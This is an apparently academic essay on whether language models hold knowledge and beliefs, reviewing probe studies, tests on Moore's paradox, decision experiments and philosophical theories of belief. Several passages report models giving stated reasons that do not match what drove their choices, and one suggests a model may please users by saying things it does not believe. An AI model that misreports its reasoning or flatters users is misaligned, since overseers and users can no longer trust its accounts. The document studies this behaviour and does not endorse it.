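An obvious complaint about most of these definitions is that they are about something else. People who ask whether a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France want to hear whether it knows this in the way a schoolteacher does. If it doesn't, a different definition that it meets won't help them. Goddu and colleagues make a more specific complaint of this kind about the term "instrumental knowledge". They say that in psychology it already means what people and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Yildirim and Paul use it for success at predicting text, which on this view is nearly the opposite.

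The general complaint is strongest against definitions that people adopt because the usual one led to an answer they didn't want. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask first whether language models have justified true beliefs and, if not, whether some other form of knowledge can meaningfully be attributed to them. That order is reasonable, but finding that models have another form of knowledge would not show that they have justified true beliefs.

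However, people often have good reasons to extend a word to new things. Engineers say that a computer has memory. This differs from a person's memory of a holiday, but the word is useful because computers also store information and retrieve it later, and no one infers from it that computers have human feelings about the past. Shanahan's approach allows such extensions, because he asks when it is appropriate to use a word, not what knowledge or belief really is. Paul's concept might be justified in the same way if it identifies something that worms, people and machines have in common and that the traditional analysis obscures.

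Whether extending the word "knows" to language models is harmless depends on what people infer from it. From "The schoolteacher knows that Paris is the capital of France," we can infer that Paris is the capital, that she believes it is, that she will give the same answer if we rephrase the question, and that she would probably be lying if she told us it was Lyon. Definitions of knowledge for language models support only some of these inferences.

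| Definition | Must it be true? | Belief? | Justification? | Any mental condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief, in Fierro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if belief is meant in the ordinary sense |
| Ranking score, in Gekhman and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tacit knowledge, in Budding | Not unless added | No | No | Not in the conditions themselves |
| Information that guides action, in Paul | Depends on whether information must be true | Not at the start | Not at the start | Depends on what counts as action |
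| Assessment of outputs, in DeVilling | No, but it must be well supported | No | Yes, of the claim | No |

A high ranking score is a good reason to expect the model to answer "Paris" to a new wording of the question, if the test used enough different wordings. Evidence of a causal common factor is a stronger reason, and it also helps predict what will happen if a developer edits the model. Neither is a reason to think the model would be lying if it said "Lyon", because these definitions leave out belief.

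Anyone who defines knowledge without belief and then writes as though the model had beliefs can therefore fairly be accused of changing the subject. The accusation doesn't apply to someone who states the new definition and draws only the conclusions it supports, though they might do better to replace "knows" with "scores 0.875" or "has a common mechanism for". Showing that the Paris sentence attributes a mental state to the model requires a definition with a mental condition. In most such definitions the condition is belief, so a tester has to find out whether the model has beliefs.

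## Testing a language model for belief

Asking a language model whether it believes something is a poor test of whether it does. Models learn to write from human text, which is full of remarks about what people believe, so a model would probably say "I believe that Paris is the capital of France" whether or not it believed anything. With people, we can also infer beliefs from the bets they choose. If Ada prefers a bet that pays a dollar if Paris is the capital to one that pays a dollar if Lyon is, she thinks Paris is more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work for a model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. However, researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and ask the same question again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

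### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking inside the model for a representation of truth. A model has one if it marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to determine what it writes. The usual tool is a probe, a classifier like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge, but trained to tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

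*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right. A test for the running example might use a few hundred sentences about capitals, including "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models succeed at so many tasks, and false beliefs would seldom explain success. Since someone could train a model on lies, they considered requiring only that the marks be reasonable given the training text, but they thought this would be much harder to test.

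A probe can be accurate without having found a representation of truth. The sentences that researchers can label with confidence are also widely believed and easy to check online, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. The test had included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

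*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. Suppose that, according to a probe, a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.95 and "Paris is not the capital of France" a probability of 0.4. The two should add up to 1, so either the model is inconsistent or the probe isn't measuring belief. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference, and coherence should also extend to combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should still add up to 1. But marks can be coherent without being marks of truth. For example, they could consistently track what is true in a novel where Lyon is the capital of France.

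*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the marks to work for different subjects. Researchers could train a probe only on sentences about plants and numbers, then try it on the sentence about Paris. If it worked, they could also use it for questions whose answers they don't know. Some early evidence went against uniformity. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth differently in plain statements about cities and in negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model that stored geography and arithmetic in different ways might still have beliefs about both, and we don't require a person's brain to store them in the same way before we say the person has beliefs about them.

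*Use* requires the marks to affect what the model does. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements like "Paris is in France" were true, then altered the supposed marks of truth to see whether the answers got worse. A more demanding test would alter the mark for "Paris is the capital of France" and ask the model to plan a visit to the French parliament. If the plan still led to Paris, the mark would not be functioning as a belief. But what a believer does also depends on its aims, which makes such tests harder to interpret. An honest guide and a dishonest one can both know where the parliament is and still give tourists different directions.

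Of the four conditions, use matters most to whether saying that a system knows something attributes a mental state to it. A database of capitals could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and nobody would conclude that it had a mind. Herrmann and Levinstein call representations that meet all four conditions "belief-like", and they aim to establish when it is useful to describe a model as having beliefs. Whether such a representation is a mental state depends on what belief is.

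### A sentence that nobody can sensibly assert

The sentence "Paris is the capital of France, but I don't believe that it is" could be true of someone who doesn't know France's capital, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G.E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and here the speaker then denies that belief.

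Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise that Moore's sentences are odd. They wrote 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed" and gave each three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They asked twelve models whether it made sense for someone to say each sentence sincerely. Eleven were versions of Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4, whose weights are public, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted sentences ending in "but that's okay" most often and those ending in "but it isn't" least often, with "but I don't believe that" in between, as people do.

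The models were reacting to more than a familiar string of words. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not make models accept them more often. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Reading aloud isn't asserting, so the oddity should disappear. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned step by step before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

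Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgments came from reasoning about Robin's beliefs. They described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Separately, they told each model that she had said Moore's sentence and asked how likely each situation was. A model that answered the second question by reasoning about the speaker would allow only situations in which it expected her to say the sentence.

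Most of the models didn't do this. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but still believes the opposite. An example is a visitor who has read the inspection report on a glass walkway and can't believe it is safe. Most of the models predicted that such a speaker would simply deny that the walkway was safe. But when told that she had uttered Moore's sentence, they treated this as a situation she might well be in. With step-by-step reasoning, models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Without it, the range was 2% to 34%. In the earlier tasks, the written reasoning of Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

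The study tests how models interpret sentences about Robin's beliefs, and it doesn't test whether the models have beliefs. A six-year-old can believe that Paris is the capital of France without noticing anything odd about Moore's sentence, and a system with no beliefs could learn to label the sentence as odd. But the results weaken one argument for belief, which is that a model's assertions must express beliefs because it never says "Paris is the capital of France, but I don't believe it". The model may avoid the sentence only because it has learned that people find it absurd. The results are weaker evidence that models can't reason about speakers, because Zheng and colleagues asked only models about Robin's situation, and people's answers might not match perfectly either.

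### Choices and the reasons given for them

A person's choices can show what she believes even when her words don't. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied this idea to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. They gave the models pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, adherence (how reliably patients take it) and durability. Neither option was better in every respect, and the model had to choose one and name the feature that mattered most.

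From each model's choices on 400 pairs, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave each feature, using the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄.

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is A's lead over B on one feature, from −2 to 2, and each b is that feature's weight. The term b₀ is any general preference for whichever option is labelled A. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, with b₀ = 0. Drug A leads by one step on efficacy and two on durability, trails by two on safety, and ties on adherence. The sum is 1.5 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so if the model chooses A and says that durability mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match its choices.

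On 100 new pairs of each kind, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, but its top feature matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were close calls between two features. Models named a different feature in 42% of cases when the formula's top two were nearly level, compared with 11% when the top one was clearly ahead. But noise doesn't explain all the mismatches. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the formula's top feature changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for removing the feature the model had named.

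This is evidence about more than text, because it links what a model chooses to what it will choose in new cases. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, the symmetry of the packaging, models named it as the most important feature in only 0.3% of cases. But the patterns they found are priorities, such as caring more about efficacy than durability, and these are at least as much like desires as like beliefs. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to believing that Paris is the capital of France. The mismatches don't show that models lack beliefs either, since people can also be wrong about their own minds, like the football fan who didn't realise which result he had been hoping for. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of belief, limited to these decisions.

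### Belief as a pattern on the surface

The idea of superficial belief comes from Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He holds that whether someone believes something depends on how they tend to act, feel and think, not on the machinery that produces these tendencies. He compares belief to personality. An extravert is anyone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever is going on in their brain. Similarly, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to be disposed to say so when asked, to go there to visit the parliament, to infer that Lyon isn't the capital, to feel surprise at a headline saying that Lyon is, and so on.

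Schwitzgebel argues that when we ask what a friend believes, we care about her dispositions to act, feel and draw conclusions. Her brain structure interests us only because it affects these dispositions. If aliens had all the same dispositions as we do but completely different insides, we would naturally say that they had beliefs. On this view, a probe can give only indirect evidence of belief, by helping to predict what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

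Schwitzgebel's list includes feelings, so consciousness matters on his account. A system with no experiences would have only part of the pattern, and would at best be an in-between case of a believer. He expects we will want to talk about what AI systems "believe" long before anyone can settle whether they are conscious, so he proposes a new word, "belief*", for the pattern without the experiences. A language model might believe* that Paris is the capital of France, and he thinks people could be forgiven for leaving out the asterisk when they speak.

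If the Paris sentence implies only that the model believes* that Paris is the capital, then on Schwitzgebel's theory it implies something short of a full belief. A behaviourist, who thinks belief consists entirely of dispositions to behave, would say the asterisk is unnecessary and the sentence implies an ordinary mental state.

### Representing the world and acting in it

Nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat the two separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models have internal representations. One of their main examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white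 or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Memorised games can't explain the model's success, because a model trained without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves played those games equally well.

Representing something is not enough for believing it, since a map represents terrain without having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this account, a language model without desires would have no beliefs.

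The best evidence that models have such dispositions comes from agents that write software. When one changes its plan after a failed test, it is natural to say it believes there is a fault in a certain file and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for doubt include the familiar points that a user sets the agent's goals and that each session starts afresh. Neither seems decisive, since a tourist guide also serves other people's goals, and a man who forgot each day's events overnight would still have beliefs during the day.

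Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. If a small change in a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. Instability is probably less of a problem for the Paris sentence than for the general claim that models have minds, because a model will usually name Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded.

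### The actor behind the role

A model will also say that the capital is Lyon if someone asks it to play a character who thinks so. On one view, models are always doing something like this. Shanahan and others have suggested treating a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use words like "believes" to predict what it will say, as we do with characters in a novel. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) considers a stronger version, on which the model plays roles but has no mental states.

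This view explains some odd behaviour well. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. We can understand the remark as part of a role the model had drifted into, without supposing that the model believed it.

The paper objects that role-play normally needs an actor. When a character sounds angry, it is because the actor, who has real beliefs and intentions, means the character to sound that way. If there is no one behind the chatbot's role, something else has to explain why the chatbot keeps to that role while searching the web, taking in new information and cooperating with other programs. A defender of the role-play view can answer that training on human text is enough to explain this. The paper accepts that answer for early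 models, whose output shifted between voices, but finds it less convincing for current ones.

The paper therefore favours a third view, that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. It distinguishes shallow mental concepts, which apply to anything that functions in the right way, from deep ones, which require particular mechanisms. Nausea is a deep concept because it involves a specific bodily system, while belief is relatively shallow. The paper also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. A model could score high on some dimensions and low on others.

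### Whether this attributes too much

Critics of such views often say that a language model only predicts the next word, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth because it helped them do that. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next word can be a reasoning task. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to find the conclusion, by reasoning or some substitute for it. These replies show that prediction and belief are compatible, but not that any model has beliefs.

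Other critics point to mistakes that models make. A well-known riddle describes a surgeon who says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" after the boy's father has died in a crash. The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. A failure of this kind is some evidence that a model lacks a belief, but it is seldom enough to rule the belief out.

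A more theoretical criticism is that language models probably lack psychological features of human belief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's account of belief, for example, includes the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs and the way beliefs grow stronger with repetition. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* responds by comparing belief to vision. Insects see, even though they detect light with a different kind of cell from ours, so a general account of vision has to leave out the details of human eyes. A general account of belief may likewise have to leave out the details of human psychology.

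Leaving out details may make too many things count as believers. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* replies that the chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model's combine in new ways and cover almost everything people write about. This difference is large but still one of degree, and someone who thinks a chess computer believes nothing may want a difference in kind.

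Grzankowski and colleagues offer one possible minimum, based on Jerry Fodor's theory of belief. A system has what they call an F-belief that Paris is the capital of France if it has an internal state that

1. means that Paris is the capital of France;
2. causes some of what the system does; and
3. interacts with its other states roughly as everyday psychology says beliefs do.

They accept that human belief may involve more than this, such as self-awareness or feeling, but they still consider an F-belief a genuine, though lean, mental state. The third condition excludes an ordinary database, which seemed to qualify as having thin beliefs. A critic can still object that calling the leaner state "mental" is a choice of words. The reply is that this state performs most of the functions we rely on when we explain people's actions by their beliefs.

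### What each theory implies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, examined the main theories of belief to see which would apply to language agents, systems that combine a language model with stored memories and goals. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated village. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories this agent had beliefs and desires. Its memories were English sentences in a text file, so on Fodor's theory its beliefs were easy to locate.

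This evidence concerns the whole agent, not the language model inside it. Suppose an agent's memory file contains the sentence "The French capital has moved to Lyon", but the model answers "Paris" when asked without the file. The agent would probably book a hotel in Lyon, so it seems to believe that Lyon is the capital, whether or not the model does. Anyone who tests the Paris sentence should therefore first decide whether it is about the agent or the model.

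Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that few theories make consciousness necessary for belief. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that they had beliefs*.

If knowing requires believing, the theories have these consequences for the running example:

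| Theory | What believing requires | Consciousness needed? | Does a true Paris sentence imply a mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere storage | The information is in the system | No | No |
| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires together best explain the system's behaviour | No | Yes, but no particular kind of internal state |
| Dispositions to act and infer | The system tends to act and reason as a believer would | No | Yes |
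| Schwitzgebel's theory | The same, plus dispositions to have experiences | Yes, for full belief | Yes for belief, only partly for belief* |
| Fodor's theory | An internal state with the right meaning and causal role | No | Yes, an internal one |
| Belief as human psychology describes it | A state that works as beliefs do in people | Only if the human role includes experience | Yes, but the sentence is probably false of current models |

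The theories also require different tests. An interpretationist should give the model a long task in which the location of the French capital matters, and see whether its actions make sense as those of a believer. A follower of Fodor should alter the internal state that seems to represent the fact and check whether the model's answers, inferences and plans all change to match. Someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's account can use both kinds of evidence to show that the model has the belief* that Paris is the capital. To show that it has the full belief, they would also need a test for consciousness, and researchers don't agree on one.
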